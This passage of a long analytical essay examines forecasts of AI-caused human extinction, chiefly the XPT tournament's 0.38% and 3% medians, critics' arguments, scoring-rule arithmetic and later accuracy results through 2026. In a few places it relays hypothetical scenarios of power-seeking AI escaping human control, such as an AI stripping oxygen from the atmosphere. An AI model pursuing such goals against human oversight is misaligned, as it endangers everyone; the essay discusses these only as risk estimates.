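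According to that comparison, the reviewers questioned the choice of experts and the participants' lack of training, and asked whether the list of earlier forecasts had anchored people's answers. Their main statistical objection was that FRI had understated the uncertainty in its results. FRI's confidence intervals are meant to show how far a median might have moved with a different set of participants. But people who have argued with each other for months don't give independent forecasts, so intervals that assume independence will be too narrow. This makes the experts' 3% less certain, though it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low. The journal version apparently kept the same methods.

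It did add a footnote about dropout. Only 111 people finished all four stages, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, but FRI also used relevant forecasts from people who had left early. That would explain why so many experts still had an answer on AI extinction. It also means the "final" medians may include forecasts from people who never saw the later arguments.

FRI's position on whom to trust did not change in the journal version, but Karger and colleagues say more there about why neither side persuaded the other much. In the Delphi method, an established way of combining expert opinion, participants usually stay anonymous and revise their answers over several rounds. XPT participants knew who was arguing for what, and the researchers concede that this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

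If so, the XPT's format may have caused some of the disagreement, and the gap between 0.38% and 3% might have narrowed if people could have revised their forecasts without losing face. The adversarial collaboration doesn't rule this out, since its participants debated one another on video calls.

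## 2024 and 2025: critics who trusted neither figure

Karger advised people facing a decision to try it with both of the tournament's figures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought governments should use neither. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, rests partly on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, officials who want to stop companies releasing AI models openly must explain why to those who would lose by it, and quoting a probability doesn't explain it unless someone can say where the number came from.

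### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic: counting past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or offering a personal judgement.

Counting past cases works when they resemble the new one. Car insurers have records of many similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change their estimate by 20%. In geopolitics the choice is harder. Tetlock's example is Greece leaving the eurozone, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people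 will lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes fill the gap. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one will strike. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large it would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that would not show whether people could control it.

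Even the estimates that look most like deductions depend on judgement. Hadshar lists one by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) to get a chance of about 14% that power-seeking AI systems will do enormous damage by 2070. Lowering each probability by 15 percentage points gives about 4%, and there are no data to determine which estimate is right.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The criticism is fair to anyone who insists on 3% rather than 0.38%, but less fair to rough estimates, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree. Humans have driven many large mammals to extinction, and many technologies have fallen short of their hype. Such evidence is too weak to show which of the tournament's two medians is closer to the truth, but it might still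 give someone reason to doubt both one in a billion and 90%.

### The best exercise of its kind as evidence against itself

Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT as the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its type. Its quality strengthens their argument, because if months of paid debate could not produce a usable number, a quick survey is unlikely to do better.

These critics point first to how widely the forecasts varied. The upper-quartile AI expert gave 12%, at least a hundred times the lower-quartile superforecaster's answer. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, shows an even wider range across all participants. Among those who did not answer exactly zero, the 5th percentile works out at about one in a million by 2100 and the 95th at about 37%. The ordinary average of their annual risks was 22 times the geometric mean. The averaging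 method therefore mattered more than the choice between the two groups, whose medians differed by a factor of eight.

A median can be useful even when the forecasts vary widely. A crowd's median guess at the weight of an ox can be good even if most of the guesses are poor, as long as the errors fall on both sides of the true weight. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of AI extinction meet this condition, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They also describe all the participants as having deep expertise, but McCluskey's account contradicts this, and some of the spread may come from people who knew little about AI.

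Their second piece of evidence is the forecasters' written reasoning, which they found to be speculation much like anyone else's, without quantitative models. The team summaries that Hadshar quotes support this. One team suggested that an AI might cool the planet because servers run better at low temperatures. Another asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth's resources when there are far more in space. A third imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding.

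Some teams did use data. One supported the argument about remote peoples with population figures, two million for the Sahara and about ten thousand for uncontacted tribes. But such figures don't show how much less likely extinction is than catastrophe.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another. People often trust a forecaster's track record when the forecaster cannot explain a number, but few would believe someone with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

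They add that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating very small risks, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of having the better score.

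The number of forecasts F would need depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule, and conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

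The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on that one. If G's floor is ε (here 0.01), F's average gain under the logarithmic rule is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Luck changes the score on a single event by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor give only orders of magnitude, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. A fuller calculation under their assumptions gives about two billion and two trillion.

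However, they have F and G forecast different events, so each has separate good and bad luck. In a tournament, people mostly answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4 per question under the logarithmic rule. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the number of questions needed is therefore roughly

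1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier rule.

| How F and G are compared | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, fuller calculation | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
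| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The essay therefore overstates the difficulty at least a thousandfold for forecasters who compete on the same questions, but this makes little practical difference to the XPT. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, and reaching 100,000 questions would take more than 2,600 tournaments of that size. If the true probabilities of those 38 events were spread evenly, as in the thought experiment, the expected number below 1% would be less than one.

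But "undetectable" is too strong. An organiser who asked only about very unlikely events would need about a thousand questions to catch an exaggerator, which is a lot of work but possible. A gross exaggerator would be easier to catch, since 300 forecasts of 1% with no event among them would already look suspicious.

Even a thousand such questions would not settle the dispute about AI, because they would have to be about things like freak weather and sudden resignations, and a forecaster could be excellent at predicting those but hopeless on questions about superintelligent machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens example is therefore a more serious objection to relying on track records than their calculation is.

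### Reciprocal scoring without shared evidence

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait until 2100, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it does not solve the lack of comparable cases or the problem of tiny probabilities. They worry that forecasters paid to match each other will settle on any number that everyone can see when evidence is scarce.

Karger and colleagues, who invented the method, had considered a similar danger. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. The forecasters could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these answers, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer.

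To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard and that the others know it. They also assume that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. This last assumption is hard to believe for AI, since months of debate in the XPT left the two groups far apart.

This is a good objection to using reciprocal scoring again on AI extinction, but it is a weaker objection to the 2022 medians, which did not come from that method.

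### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI extinction risk are too high, partly because of who makes them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. Among AI safety researchers, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a strong overlap between forecasters and effective altruists. In the XPT, this overlap could affect the experts' forecasts much more than the superforecasters', since only 9% of superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup.

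They also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who rates a tiny risk too high gets almost no penalty. They think an unsure forecaster will therefore choose a number near the top of the range.

This probably does not produce an error. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The best report under a proper scoring rule is the average, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. That average is also the forecaster's overall probability of the disaster, so it is the right number to multiply by the loss. Fear of an infinite penalty also did not stop everyone in the XPT from answering zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave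 AI extinction a probability of exactly zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons out. They argue that people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof because they use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That may be a reasonable rule for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high, since errors in the other direction could be just as large.

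If they had to use one of the tournament's figures, they would choose the superforecasters' because, they say, trained forecasters have done better than specialists in past research. This fits badly with their argument about the aliens. If a good record on other questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction, it is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure either.

### The case for writing a number down

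Molly Hickman replied the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She was a product manager at Metaculus, had previously worked at FRI and co-wrote the XPT's journal article, so she had a professional interest in the value of forecasts. She did not defend 0.38% or 3%. She thought the exact figures matter less to policymakers than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

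She first argued that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. She cited a test in which 23 NATO officers assigned very different probabilities to the same everyday phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, and Hickman asked by how much.

They do hint at numbers when they comment on Lina Khan's remark that a 15% chance of doom made her an optimist. They say 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which puts the optimist's figure near 0.015%, or one twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median.

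Hickman also argued that people can use numbers to show how they would respond to new evidence. In her example, one person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks such an attack is 80% likely and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

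The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times what this person started with. The mistake gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few people can handle very small probabilities. But it also supports Hickman's, because nobody could have found the mistake if the example had used "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of numbers.

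Her evidence that forecasts can inform policy came from the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while press articles were still contradicting each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows the value of a forecast that people keep revising. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept geopolitical forecasts, which people can check within months, whereas nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction that way.

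The two sides are closer on AI's near future. Hickman wanted to track who is repeatedly wrong about AI progress and trust them less. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI milestones, if the milestones are meaningful. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought policymakers could learn little from it because the question defined parity by exam performance.

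### Worried critics who found the figures too low

Michael Dickens (2025) writes in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* that he believes the combined forecast on Metaculus for most questions about the future. He had hoped to defer to a similar forecast for existential risks, especially those he knew little about, such as engineered diseases and nuclear winter, but found none he could rely on.

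Dickens called the XPT the most rigorous forecasting attempt. But its two groups still disagreed widely at the end, and even the experts' 3% was much lower than his own estimate. He noticed that reading the results did not change his mind. Dickens suspected, though he admitted he might be biased, that people with very low estimates don't understand how hard it is to make an AI share human aims, and McCluskey's account fitted that suspicion.

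Dickens thought the alternatives looked no better. Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while a separate set of its questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Dickens thought these forecasts seemed to contradict each other, but a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, so both can be right if only one such disaster in 40 goes on to kill everyone. He also quoted a forecaster who said that some users joked about answering low because no one would score them if humanity died out, and that one of the forecaster's own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

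Dickens trusted his own numbers more than any of these, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%. He called his estimates poorly thought out and only weakly endorsed them. He also preferred Toby Ord's estimates to those of the surveys and forecasting sites, although Ord's figure for AI is 10%.

His general doubts about long-range forecasting are sound, but they apply just as much to Ord's 10% and his own 50%, which have no track record either. A reader who rejects a forecast partly because it is lower than their own can't use it to correct their estimate. Rodriguez had noticed herself doing something similar in the interview with Karger.

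### Habits that work for a year and fail for a century

A month later the same doubts came up in an online discussion. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) had argued that humanity will probably survive the century, citing, among other estimates, the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes. A commenter objected that people become more pessimistic the longer they study AI. Another replied that every subject has specialists who have studied it for longer, and that superforecasters "seem to systematically outperform them".

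Will Aldred, who had worked full-time in forecasting, replied that most people in the field have far less faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whom Aldred had quoted, added that nobody had shown that superforecasters generally beat specialists.

Aldred relied largely on an argument from Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing the results and adjusting, but they can't do this on questions about the distant future. The habits they learn from short-term questions may also mislead them on long-term ones. Someone who forecasts events a few months away learns to assume that the world will usually change more slowly than people expect. Over 80 years, that habit could lead them to miss the largest changes, and they might not know they had it.

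Sempere also explains how forecasters who ignore small risks can build a good record. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a terrible pandemic each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. Under the Brier scoring rule, the first forecaster loses 0.0004 points to the second in each quiet year and gains 0.0396 when the pandemic comes, enough to make up for 99 quiet years. But there is an 82% chance that no pandemic comes in the first ten years, in which case the second forecaster has the better record.

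Aldred's opponent replied that someone who is right about 2% chances should pull ahead fairly quickly. That is true only after forecasts of several hundred unrelated events, so it doesn't help with a single great danger that may come once in a lifetime. The tournament's early results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, show the problem. Simple rules such as predicting no change did well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen.

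David Mathers, a superforecaster who joined the discussion, accepted part of this criticism. He said that expecting things to stay as they are is usually a useful rule of thumb for the questions superforecasters answer, but probably a poor one for a revolutionary technology. He had recently become more pessimistic about AI, though he still put the chance of doom far below 50%.

The argument gives a reason to think 0.38% may be too low, the kind of reason Narayanan and Kapoor left out, but it doesn't show that the figure is too low. Forecasts of slow change have been right for many technologies over decades as well as months, and most superforecasters in the XPT expected advanced AI this century.

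Evidence about skill at long-range forecasting is scarce. Sempere quotes Tetlock as saying in 2015 that no one can forecast anything beyond the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. A later study by Tetlock found that experts had forecast fairly well over 25 years, but the questions were about slow-moving features of world politics, where expecting little change would help.

### What to use instead

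Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop using probabilities of extinction. They want officials to watch for new evidence, use forecasts of outcomes that people can check, such as AI's effect on jobs, and adopt policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make matters worse.

In a comment on the essay, a reader named Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander was happy to support policies that help if the risk is small, but thought they should also be adequate if it is large.

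A government that refuses to use a number still has to judge how large the risk is. The $100 billion safety programme in the earlier example is worth its cost only if the chance of AI extinction is above 1.25%. A government that turns it down because no estimate is reliable makes the same choice as one that believes the risk is below 1.25%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that those who want to restrict people's freedom must prove their case first. This is a strong reply to a proposed ban on releasing models, but a weaker one to a proposal to fund research, since governments routinely spend money on dangers they can't measure well.

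The worried critics still want numbers but would get them from other people. Dickens, who was deciding what to believe himself rather than advising governments, relied on his own judgement and Ord's. In the ranking Aldred quoted, Lifland gave most weight to individuals with good judgement who had spent a long time on AI risk, such as Carlsmith. He put the forecasting group Samotsvety next, though he admitted a bias in its favour, and superforecasters in general below it. He was least sure where to put AI specialists who had good judgement but had not thought much about the risk.

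This approach at least favours people who have studied the question and can explain their reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for. But someone has to decide who has good judgement, and readers who already worry about AI will tend to see it in others who worry. An official could hardly defend a costly law by saying it follows the estimates of a few well-regarded people.

Sempere's proposals would be easier for a government to adopt. He thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with other ways of thinking about AI's future, but that forecasters too often answer questions unconnected to any decision. He would ask them whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, or whether a funder will later think its grants were worthwhile. He would also have them study a subject in depth and write a report that gives decision-makers both their predictions and their reasons.

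## From September 2025: how the first accuracy scores were read

Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman, and Sempere disagreed about extinction forecasts, but all wanted forecasts that someone could check within a few years. The XPT had also asked for some of those. By mid-2025 FRI could score 38 of them, and in September it published the results, the first direct evidence about which group had predicted better.

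In the 2024 interview, Karger had guessed that these results would be muddled. Overall they were muddled, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. However, the experts did better on all four AI outcomes that FRI singled out. Readers could therefore cite the same report as a reason to trust the experts, the superforecasters or neither.

### Four AI outcomes

Three of the outcomes were scores on standard tests for language models. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The fourth outcome was an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

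| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

AI moved faster than either group expected. The experts were less surprised, though they too had thought each outcome less likely than not.

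The last column shows how strongly each outcome favours the experts. When an event happens that one forecaster gave 8.6% and another gave 2.3%, the odds that the first is the better judge of such events go up by a factor of 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, the factors could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A reader who first trusted both groups equally would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better judges of AI progress.

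But the outcomes are not independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four. Suppose, at the other extreme, that any AI able to win the gold medal would certainly reach the three test scores too. The chance of all four outcomes is then the chance of the gold medal, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The evidence favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1, and the same reader would be 79% sure of them. The right ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, probably closer to 3.7, since a single surprise about language models could account for most of what happened.

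Even 65 to 1 would apply only to forecasts of AI progress, which are one part of an extinction estimate. In the survey after the tournament, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which no test score in 2025 measured. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement among participants about AI's near future than about its risks.

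### Equal overall, unequal on AI

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as "overall performance parity" when it announced the report on an online forum. The result would have disappointed anyone who expected the superforecasters to beat the specialists, as they reportedly beat intelligence analysts in the 2010s, and anyone who expected specialists to win easily in their own fields.

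Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

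Someone inclined to trust the AI experts can answer that the people who misjudged hydrogen were mostly not the ones who forecast AI. Accuracy averaged over several fields is a poor guide to accuracy in any one of them, and the specialists were more accurate on AI.

A defender of the superforecasters can reply that in both fields the specialists expected technology to move faster than the generalists did. If specialists habitually overestimate how fast their technology will advance, the AI experts may have come closer in 2025 simply because AI sped up. The same habit could lead them to overestimate its dangers, which would fit the forecasts of the XPT's nuclear experts, who put extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Since one field beat expectations and the other fell short, the scores can't show whether the AI experts came closer because they knew more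 or because they habitually expect fast progress.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast of the whole XPT beat individual participants by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. For AI, this counts against assuming that the world will stay as it is, a habit that served superforecasters well elsewhere, because continuing a steep trend gives a very different forecast.

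FRI had hoped to find out whether people who were accurate in the short run held different views about the long run. If they did, outsiders would have had a reason to prefer one set of extinction forecasts. FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and long-run views, and concluded mainly from these that short-run accuracy had so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are credible.

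That conclusion is sound, but it would be a mistake to read it as proof that accuracy and worry are unrelated. The accuracy scores mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they don't show whether the people who were right about AI in particular were more worried. They also contain a lot of luck, because each participant answered only some of the questions. Suppose that better forecasters really are more worried about AI, with a correlation of 0.3, but that only 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill. The correlation in the data would then be

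0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16

With 111 to 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to 0.19 to be statistically significant, so FRI could easily miss this one. It could just as easily miss a link between accuracy and low concern.

### "They were all wrong"

Dylan Matthews, who had reported on the adversarial collaboration in 2024, wrote about the new scores for Vox on 5 September 2025. His article was headlined "A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress ..."

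Matthews starts with two people who follow AI closely and had recently changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of general reasoning and is known for challenging hype, now expected human-level AI sooner than he had before. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast features leading AI scientists, had grown more doubtful that AI would soon learn on the job as people do. Matthews asks how someone less expert than either could tell who is right, and calls FRI's work one of the most promising attempts to settle such disagreements.

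The headline fairly summarizes the direction of the errors on AI, but it is less fair to the experts, who had given the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance. One outcome can't show that such a forecast was wrong. "All wrong" also leaves out the difference between the groups, which matters to a reader choosing between 0.38% and 3%. And it doesn't describe the results across all 38 questions, on which both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

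In 2026 Matthews gave a different reason for listening to people who worry about AI. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews revisits a 2015 article that warned effective altruists against being distracted by speculative AI risk, and writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." In Matthews's account, the people who took AI seriously in 2015 shared a willingness to believe that AI might become hugely important, more than any particular forecast. Some of them chose careers on that basis, and the choice turned out well.

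People who bet their careers on AI when few others would have a more impressive track record than people who answered a questionnaire. But their record shows they were right that AI would matter, which most superforecasters in the XPT also believed by 2022, and is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. It is also easy to remember the enthusiasts who were right about AI and forget those who were just as open-minded about a technology that failed.

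### A critic and the organisers work together

Neither Tetlock nor Karger seems to have moved publicly towards either group's extinction figure after the scores came out. Their next large project asked about things people could check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and government policy who answer new questions about AI every month. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity and assist in 18% of work hours by 2030.

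Tetlock and Karger co-wrote the paper on the panel, known as LEAP, with Arvind Narayanan and others. Narayanan and Kapoor had told governments to ignore extinction probabilities, but they had always supported forecasts of AI's measurable effects, so his involvement is less of a reversal than it looks. The paper's criticism that debates about AI rarely produce precise, falsifiable forecasts is also consistent with their essay.

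The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a forum reader objected. One question had asked people to predict what the panel would later conclude, but FRI had presented the answers as forecasts of AI progress. The XPT had kept people's own estimates separate from their predictions about other people, and the mistake shows how easily the two are confused when results are reported, even for checkable questions.

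### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

In 2026 a former top-ranked user of Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The poster estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions for FRI. The poster could point to hens freed from cages and families lifted out of poverty by other spending, but knew of no important decision that forecasts had clearly improved. The poster suspected that the funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

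Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied at length in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. Rosenberg said that much of FRI's influence on AI companies and national security officials was confidential, which makes it hard to confirm or rule out. One public example was that the XPT had partly inspired Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, to fund better tests of AI. Participants had expected AI to reach the top of most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreement about AI's impact had turned out not to depend on progress on those tests.

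If neither side thought that results on tests like MATH and MMLU would change their view of the danger, it is inconsistent to treat those results afterwards as vindicating one side's view. The results may still be evidence of who understands AI. But a superforecaster could be surprised by every one of them and keep a low extinction forecast without contradicting anything they said in 2022.

Another commenter criticized the superforecasters directly, writing that they were getting the wrong answer on existential risk, however reasonable their methods, and that FRI's advice had therefore plausibly made AI companies' safety policies worse. Referring to the XPT, the commenter recalled that superforecasters gave AI extinction "only a 1% chance" and called this figure "ludicrous".

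The commenter mistook the all-cause figure that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2023 for the AI figure, which was 0.38% and would presumably have seemed even more ludicrous. The larger problem is that the commenter, like Dickens in 2025, judged the forecasters by whether their answer matched a belief the commenter already held. By 2026, the commenter could have made a better argument, that the same superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years.

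FRI replied that its work with companies had mostly dealt with biological and cybersecurity risks from AI, on which superforecasters and experts had so far been fairly close. It didn't defend the figure. The reply answers the charge about safety policies reasonably well, since choosing the wrong group couldn't have spoiled advice that both groups endorse, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over extinction.

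Rosenberg, who conceded more than the critics had asked for, was "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI capabilities. Rosenberg thought it would be much more helpful if FRI could identify experts whom people should trust, which it was trying to do by finding the best AI forecasters in LEAP. Rosenberg had also been surprised by how few experts in industry and policy expected AI to transform the world in the way company leaders and safety researchers did. Because there were so few, it was hard to test their view against the others.

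In 2023, FRI presented the two groups' forecasts and let readers choose between them. It now hopes to identify individuals from both groups by their record on AI. The plan makes sense for questions about the next few years. For extinction, it faces the same difficulty as the 2025 study, because the most accurate forecasters may disagree with one another about the long run.

The original poster was not persuaded and replied to Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting tend to overrate it. In a later exchange, the poster also distrusted any argument that multiplies a small probability by a large number, because "humans are really bad at estimating small percentages." That remark was about the value of forecasting projects, but it applies at least as well to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of AI extinction.

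### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a ranking of how accurately different groups had forecast AI progress, which FRI was still working on. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, many of them from LEAP, whose panel Todd had joined in August 2025. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

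| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
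| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two rows were higher than those of most panellists, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. As in the XPT, superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts, and both groups were below the actual results. The same pattern on new questions makes the four outcomes of 2025 harder to dismiss as a fluke, though the two sets of results share a cause, a burst of progress that surprised everybody.

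Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Forecasters were far off on test scores and much closer on AI's use at work. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. Sceptics in the XPT had argued that society adopts new technology slowly, and that argument has held up better than their forecasts of capability. It may be too early to judge, though, because an economy takes time to respond.

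Todd's results also suggest that publishing in AI doesn't make someone a good judge of how fast the field moves. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. The median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Researchers recruited in the same way had given the 5% median in Katja Grace's surveys, which people often cite in support of the XPT's experts.

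Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey about the end of 2025, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also nearly exact on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. On simple computer tasks, the median was 60%, which Epoch AI called fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but it later raised the result to 72.6%. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which is easier than looking three years ahead from 2022, but they show that underestimating AI was not inevitable.

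A reader who uses Todd's ranking to decide whom to trust would have to trust the heads of AI companies over the AI experts. According to FRI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, more than eight times the XPT experts' figure for the whole century. Chief executives can predict what AI will do next year partly because they have seen unreleased models and help decide what their companies build, but these advantages don't help much in predicting whether AI will wipe out humanity. The ranking is good evidence about AI progress but an unreliable basis for estimating the chance of extinction.

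### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's recent surveys ask about catastrophe rather than extinction, so there are no newer figures to compare directly with the XPT's extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%. The XPT's catastrophe forecasts can be compared with those in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which presents new forecasts made by AI models alongside those of LEAP's experts.

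| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
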